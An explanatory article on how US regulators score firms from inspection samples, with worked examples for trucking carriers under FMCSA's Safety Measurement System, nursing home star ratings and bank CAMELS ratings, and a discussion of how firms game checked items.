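# Scoring regulated firms from inspection samples, and the gaming of checked items

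## What it means to score a firm from a sample

In inspection scoring, a regulator examines a small part of what a firm does, turns the findings into a score, and steps in when the score crosses a set line. The score can be a number, a letter grade, a colour or a rank. Authorities in the United States score trucking companies, nursing homes, banks, nuclear reactors and restaurants this way, and some ratings and audits of AI developers are similar. The main dispute is whether a good score means that a firm is safe or only that it does well on the things inspectors check.

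### Why regulators sample

Regulators rarely have the staff to look at everything. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which polices workplace safety in the US, is an extreme case. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) cites a count by the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, of 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces. At that staffing, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit each of its workplaces once. Unions want more inspectors, so they have a reason to pick a dramatic figure. But even if the true figure were a tenth of that, inspectors would visit a typical workplace only about once every 19 years.

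The OECD accepts in its toolkit for inspectorates that inspections "cannot take place everywhere and address everything". Some legal systems nevertheless interpret the law as requiring inspectors to enforce every rule on everyone. According to the OECD's *Criterion 3. Risk focus and proportionality*, inspectors working under such laws still skip firms for lack of time, and their choice of which to skip is arbitrary. Black and Baldwin (2010) similarly argue in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* that regulators have always been selective, and that a formal scheme forces them to select openly.

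A regulator that admits to choosing which firms it inspects needs a way to decide which to visit next. The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview, contrasts visiting every premises yearly with visiting some every six months, others every year and the rest every two years. Opponents of the unequal schedule object that it goes easier on some firms and gives officials too much discretion. The OECD favours it anyway, and wants inspectors to weigh the danger of the activity, the size of the operation, who lives nearby and the firm's record, while keeping up a base level of visits so that supervision stays credible.

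A firm's record therefore sums up past inspections and helps to decide future ones. *Guidance on Risk-Based Inspection* (2024), written for inspectors in Kosovo, describes a sequence from a firm's risk profile to prioritised inspections, and then to an inspection record that the inspectorate learns from. A firm with a good score is inspected less often, so if it gets worse, the regulator may be slow to find out. The OECD's base level of visits also helps with this problem.

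### From sample to intervention

Calder Coatings is an invented paint factory with 110 workers and 200 machines. Ten safety rules apply to it. Inspectors check three: every machine must have a guard over its moving parts, the fire exits must be clear, and every worker must have an up-to-date training record. They do not check the other seven, which cover solvent fumes, electrical earthing, forklift brakes, leak tests on tanks, rest breaks, breathing masks, and cutting the power before anyone repairs a machine.

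The three rules are Calder's checked items, meaning the rules, records or practices that an inspector examines and that count towards the score. Choosing them leaves the most room for error, because what matters is not the same as what an inspector can see in a day. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English public health care, borrow a distinction between "dials", which measure something well, and "tin openers", which only give a reason to look further. They add that no usable data exist for some of what matters. At Calder, a missing guard is close to a dial. A lapsed training record is a tin opener, because records can be out of date for a well-trained worker and complete for an incompetent one.

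Next, the inspector draws the inspection sample, which is the part of the firm's items, sites, days or records that she examines. She comes on one day and looks at 20 machines, all the exits and 20 training records. Suppose 20 of the 200 machines lack guards. If she picks her 20 at random, she will find two unguarded machines on average, but she will find none on about one visit in nine and four or more on about one in eight. So the score can vary between visits even if nothing at the factory changes.

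This time she finds two missing guards, one blocked exit and four lapsed records. The regulator weights each finding by the harm it expects: five points for a guard, eight for an exit and one for a record. The total is 10 + 8 + 4 = 22 points. The weights usually come from someone's judgment, though they look like measurements. Black and Baldwin warn that a number can hide the doubts of the official who chose it. Regulators also use weights to influence what firms do. Black and Baldwin mention a regulator that triples the marks for management systems because it wants firms to improve them.

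Many schemes add self-reported data, such as the firm's own injury log, which can be unreliable. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) covers a report by the Labor Department's internal watchdog, which had found that an average of 59% of establishments failed to send OSHA their required yearly injury reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA's own inspection records also had errors. When the agency reviewed 27 case files of inspections that the law might have barred, its officials attributed 23 of them to coding errors.

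The regulator then adjusts for size or exposure, since a bigger firm has more places for something to go wrong. Calder also has 11 points from a visit 18 months ago, so its total is 33, or 30 points per 100 workers. Whether dividing by headcount is fair depends on how the inspector sampled. If she looks at 20 machines in every factory, a factory with twice the workers and the same share of bad machines will show about the same number of faults and get half the score. For a sample of fixed size, the regulator should divide by the number of things the inspector examined.

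The regulator then compares the result with the intervention threshold, the score at which it acts. If the threshold is 25, Calder is over it. This is an absolute score, because the standard is fixed. If the regulator instead acted on the worst fifth of paint factories, Calder would have a relative score, and whether the regulator acted would depend partly on how other factories did. Both designs have known side effects. Bevan and Hood describe a threshold effect, in which firms that do better than the threshold have a reason to slip back towards it, and a ratchet effect, in which managers avoid doing much better than they have to because this year's results set next year's target.

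When a firm's score crosses the threshold, the regulator acts, perhaps with a warning letter, an investigation or a restriction on what the firm may do. The score is little help in predicting which of these will work. As Black and Baldwin point out, a high-risk firm may be ignorant but willing to comply, or ignorant and hostile, and advice will help only where there is some goodwill. Spending money on the firm with the highest score is also not always the best use of it. In their example, £5,000 of enforcement cuts one firm's risk from 80 units to 20, and another's from 90 to 70. A regulator that always starts with the riskiest firm would spend the £5,000 on the second and reduce risk by 20 units instead of 60.

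Finally, a finding counts only for a set time, called the retention window. If the window is two years, the 11 older points drop out six months after the visit, Calder's score falls from 30 to 20, and the firm is back under the threshold without having fitted any guards. A longer window would reduce the effect of luck in small samples, but it would also count faults against a firm long after it had fixed them.

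### What the score leaves out

The score is supposed to reflect underlying performance, which for Calder is how often people get hurt or fall ill. If most of the harm comes from solvent fumes and from repairs on machines that someone forgot to switch off, Calder could fit all its guards, clear the exit, and renew the training records without preventing much of it. Its score could still reach a perfect zero once the old findings lapsed.

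Scoring the firm this way takes two inferences from part to whole, and they have very different support. Going from 20 machines to 200 is ordinary statistics, provided that the inspector chose the machines at random. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces the early use of such sampling to the US military, which tested bullets in the Second World War by firing some of them, since testing all would have left none to ship. Going from guards to solvent fumes requires assuming that firms good at one tend to be good at the other, however many machines the inspector checks and however well they are chosen. Bevan and Hood call this assumption synecdoche, taking a part to stand for a whole.

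Firms also differ from bullets in that they know they are being tested. *Inspection games*, a handbook chapter on the mathematics of inspection, starts from a standard statistical test and adds a party who can manipulate the data to hide a violation, which turns a statistical problem into one of game theory.

### Four ways to game the score

Gaming means raising the score without a matching gain in underlying performance. Calder could do it in four ways.

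The firm could move effort to the checked items. Suppose its maintenance crew has 40 hours a week and used to spend ten of them on guards, exits and paperwork. After the warning letter, the managers raise that to 25 hours. The guards go on, but the ventilation filters clog. Nobody has lied or broken a rule about inspections, and the managers may not think of it as gaming. Whether it is gaming depends on where the injuries come from. If missing guards were the main cause, the shift is what the regulator wanted.

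A firm could comply only when it expects an inspection. If its machines run faster without guards and the inspector always comes in March, the crew can fit the guards in February and take them off in April. The inspector is sampling days as well as machines, and a day in March is a bad sample of the year. Surprise visits make this harder, though a firm with an hour's warning can still clear a blocked fire exit.

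Calder could also alter what the inspector samples or what the firm reports. Managers might lead the inspector to the newer hall, lock the worst machines in a shed, backdate training certificates, or record a crushed hand as a first-aid case. Some of this is fraud and some exploits loose definitions. Either is easy to suspect but hard to prove from gaps in the data alone. The 59% of establishments that sent OSHA no injury report may have been hiding something or may not have known about the form, and OSHA could not tell whether a given establishment had to report.

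The last way is to influence the assessor. Calder's managers could persuade the inspector to record the blocked exit as a minor fault, complain to the inspector's boss, or hint at a job. Firms have more opportunity to do this when the assessor is a third-party auditor, a private body that the firm often chooses and pays. Calder doesn't need to offer a bribe, because the auditor knows it can hire someone more lenient next year.

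### Two rival claims

Defenders of scoring argue that checked items represent the rest, so a better score means a safer firm. They reason that the same management affects both. A manager who lets boxes pile up in front of an exit probably lets the filters clog too, and a safety officer hired to deal with the inspector will also notice the fumes. On this view, checking three rules is a quick way to estimate compliance with all ten.

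Scores might separate careful firms from careless ones, so that a bad score predicts injuries. Raising a firm's score might also make that firm safer, but the first can be true without the second. For example, well-kept machine guards may be a sign of a careful manager, but fitting guards under threat of a fine does not make a manager careful.

Critics argue that firms improve only what is checked, and that the rest stays the same or gets worse as firms shift effort away from it. They can cite Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. If that is right, a score might predict injuries well until the regulator attaches penalties to it.

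Bevan and Hood sort organisations into "saints", who report their own failings; "honest triers", who neither advertise their failings nor fiddle the data; "reactive gamers", who share the regulator's aims but will play the system; and "rational maniacs", who do not share those aims and conceal what they do. A target works tolerably well if saints and honest triers are and remain the majority, but honest triers may see gamers get the rewards and learn from them. A regulator who does not know the mix of firms cannot tell what a perfect score means. Calder's perfect score might mean that all ten rules are in good order, that the three checked rules are in order at the expense of the other seven, that the guards are on but so badly fitted that they protect nobody, or that the records are false.

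Scoring could still be worth having even if the critics are right about firms. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Lazear (2004) argues that when auditors are few, a small chance of auditing any item on a tax return may deter no cheating, while announcing which items they will certainly audit at least deters cheating on those. He compares this to telling drivers which miles of road the police will patrol. Formal models show when announcing the items is the better choice. For Calder, the answer depends on whether the three rules are the ones that keep people from getting hurt.

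Several kinds of evidence bear on the two claims, and each has a blind spot:

- Theory shows what a firm with given costs and penalties would do. It cannot show how large the effect is in a real industry.
- Validation tests whether the score predicts underlying performance, for instance whether factories with bad scores go on to have more injuries. A score can pass this test without having made anyone safer.
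- Natural experiments compare firms or periods that a rule change, or an accident of timing, happened to treat differently. They can show what scoring causes, as long as the two groups would otherwise have moved alike.
- Randomised experiments let chance decide which firms get an inspection, or who picks the auditor. They give the firmest answer about cause, but only for the outcomes the researchers measured. A trial that counted nothing except Calder's guards, exits and training records could not settle this dispute.
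- Comparing records means setting what a firm reported against a source it does not control, such as hospital admissions against its injury log. That can expose false or missing reports, though a gap alone does not prove that the scoring scheme caused it.

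## How the United States scores trucking companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates about 764,000 companies, which it calls carriers, that run trucks and buses across US state lines. Since 2010, the agency has used its Safety Measurement System to choose which carriers to investigate. The steps resemble those at Calder Coatings, but the score is relative, so a carrier risks investigation when it does worse than similar carriers.

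FMCSA uses the system to prioritise its own work and decides under separate procedures whether a carrier is fit to operate, so a bad score does not in itself close a company down.

### Where the findings come from

Most findings come from roadside inspections, in which certified inspectors, usually state or local police, check a driver, a truck or both. FMCSA's *Revisions to DataQs Requirements for MCSAP Grant Funding* (2026) reports about 3 million inspections and 5 million violations a year. A violation on the inspection report counts even if the officer writes no ticket.

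States also report crashes. A crash counts, whoever caused it, if it kills someone, sends someone to a medical facility or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. For some types of crash, the carrier can submit evidence that the crash was not preventable, and FMCSA leaves it out if it agrees. Investigators also examine carriers' own records, remotely or at their offices.

Carriers report their fleet size and yearly mileage on a form they must update every two years. These figures affect two of the scores and may have become less reliable in 2026. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026), the agency stopped enforcing updates due on or after 1 June while it fixed problems with Motus, its new registration system.

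The inspection sample is far from random. Some inspections begin when an officer stops a driver for speeding. FMCSA also steers inspectors towards carriers with bad scores or little recent history, and each state has its own enforcement priorities. The American Trucking Associations, a trade group, complained that scores often reflect where a carrier operates more than how safely it operates. FMCSA replied in *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) that adjusting for differences between states had not made it better at identifying high-risk carriers. It also wants states to tailor enforcement to local problems, which is a good reason for uneven inspection but does little to help carriers whose routes run through the strictest states.

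### Seven categories and their weights

FMCSA sorts violations and crashes into seven categories and scores each one separately. The last three columns of the table give the intervention thresholds, as percentiles, for passenger carriers, carriers of hazardous materials and all other carriers. A higher percentile is worse.

| Category | Examples of what counts | Divided by | Minimum data for a percentile | Passenger | Hazardous | Other |
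|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | speeding, texting, seat belts | fleet size and use | 3 inspections with a violation | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Crash Indicator | reported crashes | fleet size and use | 2 crashes | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | driving too long, missing or false logs | driver inspections | 3 inspections with a violation | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Vehicle Maintenance | brakes, lights, tyres, loose cargo | vehicle inspections | 5 inspections with a violation | 65 | 75 | 80 |
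| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | use or possession | driver inspections | 1 inspection with a violation | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Hazardous Materials Compliance | labels, leaking containers | inspections of vehicles with hazardous loads | 5 inspections with a violation | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Driver Fitness | licences, medical certificates | driver inspections | 5 inspections with a violation | 65 | 75 | 80 |

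According to FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), thresholds are lowest in the three categories that the agency found to have the strongest link to crashes, and lower for buses and hazardous loads because their crashes tend to do more harm. A carrier comes under the hazardous-materials thresholds if it holds a special safety permit, or if inspectors have found it hauling such loads at least twice in the past 24 months, including at least once in the past 12, and in at least 5% of its vehicle inspections.

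FMCSA gives each violation a severity weight from 1 to 10 based on how much it contributes to crash risk. A missing log of the driver's hours has a weight of 5, an inoperative brake lamp 6 and a badly worn tyre 8. In four categories, FMCSA adds 2 points if the inspector puts the driver or truck out of service, meaning off the road until the problem is fixed.

The weights are based partly on statistics and partly on judgment. Enforcement experts first grouped similar violations, so that data on common violations could help estimate the risk of rare ones. Analysts then ran regressions on the crash and violation histories of individual drivers, and the experts adjusted the results for how bad the crashes were likely to be. Because FMCSA scales the weights separately within each category, a weight of 5 for a log violation does not represent the same risk as a weight of 5 for a licence violation.

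The agency has corrected its checked items many times. Until 2012, companies with open trailers scored badly on cargo because inspectors could see their loads. Under old rules, a carrier could also receive 5 penalty points if an officer recorded "speeding" without a figure, but 4 if the officer specified 6 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. A driver who had lost his licence over an unpaid parking ticket could count against his employer as heavily as one who had lost it for dangerous driving.

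### From five inspections to an alert

In Hours-of-Service Compliance, which covers limits on driving time and the logs that drivers keep to show they obeyed them, FMCSA calculates a measure like this:

measure = sum of (severity weight × time weight) over all violations ÷ sum of time weights over all driver inspections

The time weight is 3 for the past six months, 2 for six to 12 months ago and 1 for 12 to 24 months ago. Inspections that found no violations still count in the denominator. FMCSA counts each type of violation once per inspection, and caps the severity points from one inspection at 30 per category before it applies the time weight.

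Larkin Haulage is an invented carrier that moves furniture in tractor-trailers. Inspectors have checked its drivers five times in two years:

| Inspection | What the inspector found on hours | Severity | Time weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months ago | no log, driver out of service (5 + 2); trailer number not entered (1) | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 months ago | nothing | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 months ago | driver withheld supporting documents | 7 | 2 | 14 |
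| 14 months ago | nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 months ago | shipping document number not entered | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The points add up to 39 and the time weights to 10, so Larkin's measure is 3.9. The driver with no log accounts for 21 of the 39 points. If he had kept one, the measure would have been 1.8.

FMCSA then compares Larkin with carriers that have had a similar number of inspections, since small samples vary more. In this category the peer groups are 3–10, 11–20, 21–100, 101–500 and more than 500 inspections. Within each group, FMCSA ranks the carriers that have at least one violation from 0 for the lowest measure to 100 for the highest. Suppose that Larkin's group has 1,000 carriers and 720 of them have a lower measure. Larkin is then at about the 72nd percentile, and it gets an alert because the threshold for a general carrier is 65. If its peers had done worse, with only 600 below Larkin,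 the same five inspections would have brought no alert. Even if the whole industry improved, some carriers would still have high percentiles.

Five months later, Larkin has had no new inspections, and its oldest one has dropped out because it is more than 24 months old. The others have lost weight too. Larkin now has 23 points divided by total time weights of 6, a measure of 3.8, which is hardly different. But only two inspections with a violation remain, and FMCSA requires three before it gives a carrier a percentile in this category. The alert disappears because a one-point violation, a missing shipping number, became too old to count.

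If Larkin had instead passed two more inspections right after the first calculation, its measure would have fallen to 39 ÷ 16, or 2.4. A carrier with good drivers therefore has a reason to welcome inspections.

### Dividing by trucks and miles

Dividing by inspections works for logs because an inspector usually discovers a bad log after stopping the truck. Speeding is often the reason for the stop. A carrier with one speeding stop and a carrier with 50 might both show a violation at nearly every inspection, so FMCSA divides the Unsafe Driving points by the size of the fleet and how hard it works:

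measure = sum of (severity weight × time weight) over all violations ÷ (average number of trucks × utilisation factor)

The average is the mean of the fleet's size now, six months ago and 18 months ago. Larkin had 12, 10 and 8 tractors at those times, so its average is 10. The utilisation factor gives credit for mileage. For fleets made up mostly of tractor-trailers or motorcoaches, it is 1 below 80,000 miles per truck a year, 1 + (miles per truck − 80,000) ÷ 133,333 from 80,000 to 160,000, and 1.6 from 160,000 to 200,000. Above 200,000, or if the carrier has reported no mileage in 24 months, it is 1. Fleets with a larger share of smaller trucks have their own scale, which goes up to 3.

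Suppose the same five inspections also found a driver texting two months ago (10 × 3) and unbelted passengers five and nine months ago (7 × 3 and 7 × 2). That makes 65 points. Larkin reports 120,000 miles per truck, so its mileage factor is 1.3 and its measure is 65 ÷ (10 trucks × 1.3), or 5.0. FMCSA ranks it among tractor-trailer and motorcoach fleets with three to eight inspections that found violations of this kind. Clean inspections would not lower this measure.

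Changing its reported mileage would change Larkin's measure. If Larkin claimed 160,000 miles per truck, its measure would fall to 4.1 without any change on the road. If it let its mileage go out of date, the measure would rise to 6.5. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, warned FMCSA that giving credit for mileage gives carriers a reason to overstate their miles. Carriers lose that credit when their figures are out of date, so fleets that drive many miles per truck still have a reason to report while the agency is not enforcing updates. Since July 2025 FMCSA has also excluded carriers with an Unsafe Driving measure of 250 or more from the ranking and assigned them the 100th percentile, so that faulty data do not distort other carriers' ranks.

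### What sets off an alert, and what follows

An investigation alone can also trigger an alert. FMCSA lists certain violations as acute or critical. An acute violation, such as employing a driver known to have tested positive for drugs or jamming the device that records driving hours, is so severe that one instance is enough. A critical violation, such as false logs, is a pattern that must turn up more than once and in at least 10% of the records the investigator checks. Either kind triggers an alert in its category if an investigator found it within the past 12 months, even if the carrier has a low percentile or none at all.

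If an investigator checked 40 of Larkin's logs, at least four would have to be false for Larkin to get the alert. One false log out of eight would meet the 10% threshold but would not be a pattern. This standard is fixed, although the system otherwise scores companies relative to one another. The result still depends on luck, as with any small sample. If exactly a tenth of all Larkin's logs were false, an investigator who drew 40 at random would find four or more only about 58% of the time.

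If a carrier has an alert in any category, FMCSA can send it an automated warning letter, direct roadside inspectors to its trucks, investigate remotely from documents the carrier supplies, or visit its offices to look at one problem or at everything. FMCSA recalculates the scores monthly, and the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015 requires a review of any carrier whose data place it among the highest-risk carriers for four months in a row.

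### Who can see the scores

The same 2015 law removed property carriers' percentiles and alerts from the public website. Congress doubted their accuracy, so it ordered a review by the National Academies of Sciences and barred FMCSA from publishing them again until it had dealt with the faults the reviewers found. Property carriers can still log in to see their own results, and enforcement staff can see everyone's. The public can see most percentiles for passenger carriers, but not those for crashes or hazardous materials.

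Under the law, anyone can still look up a carrier's inspections, crashes, investigations and registration details. FMCSA also publishes its formulas, so a company with enough time or software could estimate Larkin's percentile without asking Larkin.

Insurers use safety records to decide which carriers to cover and at what price, and shippers and freight brokers use them to screen the companies they hire. In a 2025 Insurance Journal guide, an insurer advised carriers to keep checking their current results while changes were pending, and welcomed the planned method because one bad inspection would do less damage. Violations also affect drivers, since they appear on the federal records that trucking companies consult before hiring, as Land Line's *FMCSA shores up state DataQ responsibilities* explains. A carrier may still lose business over an alert that leads only to a warning letter from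 the government.

### Challenging a record

Carriers and drivers dispute records through an online system called DataQs. In 2024 they filed 63,548 requests about inspections and violations, roughly one for every 47 inspections in a year, and 8,314 about crashes. If a court dismisses the ticket behind a violation or finds the driver not guilty, FMCSA removes the violation. If the court convicts the driver of a different charge, the violation's weight falls to 1. The carrier or driver must submit certified court papers to get either change.

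Most disputes never reach a court. Under the old process, many states sent those disputes first to the officer who had written up the violation, which Overdrive's *DataQs reform* (2026) describes as one of truckers' chief complaints. FMCSA does not run the state police, but it funds much of their truck inspection work through grants, and in April 2026 it made new rules for DataQs a condition of those grants.

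States now have to offer three rounds of review:

- In the initial review, the state must decide within 21 days, and the officer who wrote the report cannot be the only person behind a refusal.
- For a reconsideration, also due within 21 days, the state must use experts who took no part in the first decision. Neither the officer nor the officer's immediate supervisor may decide it.
- The final review goes to a senior official or an independent panel, who have 45 days. FMCSA had proposed 30, and lengthened it after the California Highway Patrol and the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an enforcement body, said that panels would be hard to convene so quickly.

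A state that refuses a correction must name the decision-maker, list the evidence and give reasons. The person who complains still bears the burden of proof. Challenges must be brought within three years of an inspection or five years of a crash, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide*.

The process can still take most of the six months in which a new violation has triple weight. A carrier has 30 days to appeal after each refusal, and if it uses them all and goes through every round, it could wait 147 days for a final answer. The Truckload Carriers Association told FMCSA that many of its members thought even 21 days was too long for data that the agency updates monthly.

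Reviewers have complaints as well. The Kansas Highway Patrol feared that extra rounds would bring more fraudulent requests. One person's guess, in Heavy Duty Trucking, is that about a third of requests come from paid third parties and have no merit. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA*, reported in October that all 50 states now comply with the new rules. There are no figures yet on whether reviews have become faster or corrections more common. FMCSA plans to publish each state's review times once it has enough data.

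### The changes approved in 2024

In November 2024 FMCSA approved a redesign, after rejecting a more complex statistical model that the National Academies had recommended. FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology* compares the redesign with the current method. The agency would combine more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups, and count each group once per inspection however many of its codes the officer cited. Drug and alcohol violations would move into Unsafe Driving. Vehicle Maintenance would split in two, with one part covering faults a driver could spot by walking around the truck.

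The new system would replace the 1-to-10 weights with weights of 1 and 2. A group of violations would count 2 if any violation in it put the driver or vehicle out of service or, in Unsafe Driving, could disqualify the driver. Every other group would count 1. Larkin's withheld documents count seven times as much as its missing shipping number under the current weights, but each would count 1 under the new ones.

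The two-level severity scale was the most contested change. Several trade groups wanted a simpler scale but thought two levels could not separate serious violations from minor ones, and the American Bus Association worried that the change would hide how each violation relates to safety. FMCSA answered that precise weights matter less than whether a violation happened, because badly managed carriers pile up violations of every kind. By its own analysis, the carriers that the redesign as a whole would pick out have a crash rate 10% higher than those the current method picks out. FMCSA's reasoning repeats the defenders' argument about management. If it is right, a missing shipping number is useful evidence of how a carrier is managed, even though it hurts nobody.

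FMCSA would also replace the peer groups with what it calls proportionate percentiles. Now, a carrier that goes from 10 driver inspections to 11 changes peer groups in Hours-of-Service Compliance, and its percentile can jump even if its driving has not changed. The new calculation would use the exact number of inspections or crashes, so carriers would no longer move between groups. Bus companies asked FMCSA to compare motorcoaches only with each other, but the agency counted only 1,963 motorcoach carriers and thought that was too few for stable rankings.

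The threshold for Hazardous Materials Compliance would rise from 80 to 90 for all carriers. The Driver Fitness threshold would rise from 65 to 75 for passenger carriers, from 75 to 85 for hazardous-materials carriers and from 80 to 90 for the rest. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, asked whether a category was useful for judging safety if a carrier had to be worse than 90% of its peers before anyone acted. FMCSA replied that the higher thresholds would concentrate enforcement where crash risk is highest, and that carriers could still learn from the lower percentiles.

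Two smaller changes concern old violations and mileage. Today a carrier with no violation in the past year can keep its Hours-of-Service percentile if its latest inspection, more than a year ago, found one. Under the new rule, a carrier whose violations are all at least 12 months old would get no percentile in any category that FMCSA scores from roadside violations. Safety campaigners objected that a carrier may have no recent violations because nobody has inspected it. FMCSA replied that it audits new carriers and uses software that directs inspectors to companies with little history. Carriers would also get mileage credit up to 250,000 miles per truck, because the agency finds that they now report mileage more completely than in 2009.

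None of this was in force by early December 2026. In the 2024 notice, FMCSA promised another notice with a launch date, and there is no sign that it has issued one. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still listed the overhaul as pending. Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026), from late October, does not mention a launch, but this is weaker evidence because the article lists formal rules and FMCSA changes the scores by notice. The best evidence is the agency's own methodology, which still had the 1-to-10 weights, the peer groups and the old thresholds after a revision in May 2026. The revision added 19 violations to the checked items and reworded the descriptions of 11 others, but did not change the formulas.

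## How nursing homes, banks, reactors and restaurants are scored

Other regulators in the United States score firms differently from FMCSA. Nursing homes receive public star ratings, while banks receive a numerical rating that they must keep confidential. The nuclear regulator places each plant in one of five columns, each with its own regulatory response, and restaurants in New York City post a letter grade in their windows.

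### Nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, gives each participating nursing home one to five stars. According to CMS's *State-Level Health Inspection Cut Point Table* (2026), the main aim is to help residents and families easily understand how good a home is. The overall rating is based on health inspections, staffing and quality measures.

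State inspectors make an unannounced visit to each nursing home at least once every 15 months. They interview, observe and read the records of about a fifth of the residents, up to 35 in a large home. CMS gives each fault points according to how serious it was and how many residents it affected. A fault that affected few residents usually gets 4 points if it could have caused more than minimal harm, 20 if it did harm someone, and 50 if it put residents in immediate jeopardy. Immediate jeopardy means that serious injury or death was likely unless the home acted at once. CMS adds more points if inspectors have to return more than once to confirm that the home has fixed its faults.

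Since July 2025 CMS has counted the last two standard inspections instead of three, weighting the latest at 75% and the earlier one at 25%. Complaint investigations also add points for up to three years. Elm House, an invented home with no complaints, got 32 points at its latest inspection for one fault that harmed a resident and three lesser ones. It got 58 at the inspection before that for immediate jeopardy and two lesser faults. Its weighted score is 0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 58, or 38.5. If its next inspection finds nothing, the score falls to 8 and the immediate-jeopardy finding stops counting.

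CMS then ranks homes within each state, because some states inspect more strictly than others. The best 10% get five stars for inspections, the worst 20% get one, and CMS divides the rest about equally among two, three and four. But this means a tenth of homes in every state get five stars, however bad the state's homes are, and families near a state border can't reliably compare inspection stars across it.

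The cut points change every month, but a home keeps its inspection stars until its own score changes. CMS then rates it against the latest cut points. While its score stays the same, Elm House, unlike Larkin Haulage, can't be marked down just because others improve.

Nursing homes send CMS their payroll data every quarter for the staffing part of their score. CMS uses the data to calculate nursing hours per resident, weekend staffing, and nurse and administrator turnover, and adjusts the hours for how much care residents need. Homes report the data themselves, but auditors can compare the data with what the homes paid.

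The quality part covers measures such as pressure ulcers, falls with serious injury and the use of antipsychotic drugs. Much of the data comes from assessments that the home's own nurses fill in for each resident. Some measures, such as returns to hospital, come from insurance claims, which are harder for the home to influence. Since January 2026, CMS has added claims data to the homes' own assessments when it measures antipsychotic use in long-stay residents, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*. That measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, so a home can improve its figure by recording the diagnosis. According to CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, the agency audits these diagnoses and adjusts the ratings of homes that recorded them wrongly.

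CMS sets the quality cut-offs nationally and raises them as homes improve. In July 2026 it raised each one by half of the average improvement since January 2025, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh*. If the average home had gained 40 points, the cut-offs would have risen by 20, and a home 10 points above a cut-off would have lost a star if its score had stayed the same. Plante Moran's *CMS updates Five-Star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026), written by an accounting firm for its clients, warned that homes could lose stars this way. Raising the cut-offs by half the gain is a compromise between a fixed standard, which most homes would eventually pass, and a pure ranking, which would give the average home no credit for improving.

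To get a home's overall rating, CMS starts with its inspection stars. It adds a star for five-star staffing and subtracts one for one-star staffing, then does the same for quality. A home with three inspection stars can therefore end up with anywhere from one to five, and the home itself supplies much of the data behind the difference. But a home with only one inspection star can gain at most one more.

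CMS and the states base fines and stops on payments for new residents on particular inspection findings, not on star ratings. The homes with the worst inspection records can enter the Special Focus Facility programme, in which inspectors come about twice as often and a home that fails to improve can lose its Medicare and Medicaid funding. A rating below three stars still affects a home's income, because it puts off families and rules the home out of a scheme that lets some groups of doctors and hospitals send Medicare patients to nursing homes without the usual three days in hospital first.

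### Banks

American regulators rate more than 8,500 banks and credit unions from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), by the count in Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The name of the rating, CAMELS, comes from its six components:

- Capital adequacy: whether the bank has enough of a cushion to absorb losses.
- Asset quality: mainly whether borrowers will repay their loans.
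- Management: how well directors and executives control the bank's risks.
- Earnings: whether profits are large and steady enough to support the bank.
- Liquidity: whether it can find cash when customers want their money.
- Sensitivity to market risk: how much it would lose if, say, interest rates moved.

Examiners rate each component and then give the bank a composite rating. They have no formula for the composite. The standards are absolute, but they rely on words such as "satisfactory" and "deficient", whereas FMCSA uses arithmetic.

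Most banks get a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 if they are small, well capitalised and well rated. Examiners cannot read every loan file, so they usually pick the largest loans, new ones, loans already in trouble and loans to the bank's own insiders, and sometimes add a random sample. They also test controls, for instance by following a few loans from application to approval to check that staff kept to the bank's limits. If examiners read 150 files out of 4,000 and find 15 bad loans, they can't conclude that a tenth of all the loans are bad, because they went looking for bad loans. But if those 150 loans make up half the money lent, the examiners know a great deal about whether the bank could fail. Calder's inspector needed a random sample to estimate a rate, but bank examiners mostly want to find serious losses.

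A rating stays in force until examiners change it, usually at the next examination. Regulators tell only the bank's directors and senior managers, who are not allowed to publish it. The bank can appeal within the agency, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out that banks generally cannot challenge ratings in public. Regulators keep ratings secret partly because publishing a poor one, such as a 4, could start a run on the bank.

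A bank counts as "well managed" only if its composite and Management ratings are both 2 or better. That status lets the bank or its parent company expand into some kinds of business without asking permission, so a 3 for Management can hold back a bank whose finances are sound. Regulators usually take formal enforcement action against a bank with a composite rating of 4. Banks with worse ratings also pay higher deposit insurance premiums and have less favourable access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve.

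### The proposal to narrow the Management rating

In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the regulators agree common standards, proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) would change how examiners judge Management in several ways:

- They would stop giving Management "special consideration" when they set the composite.
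- They would no longer assess succession planning, how the bank responds to auditors and supervisors, or its willingness to serve the community's banking needs.
- They would generally give a 3 or worse for weak risk management only if it created material financial risk. A bank could still get a 3 for unreliable financial reports, a failure to safeguard assets or serious breaches of the law.
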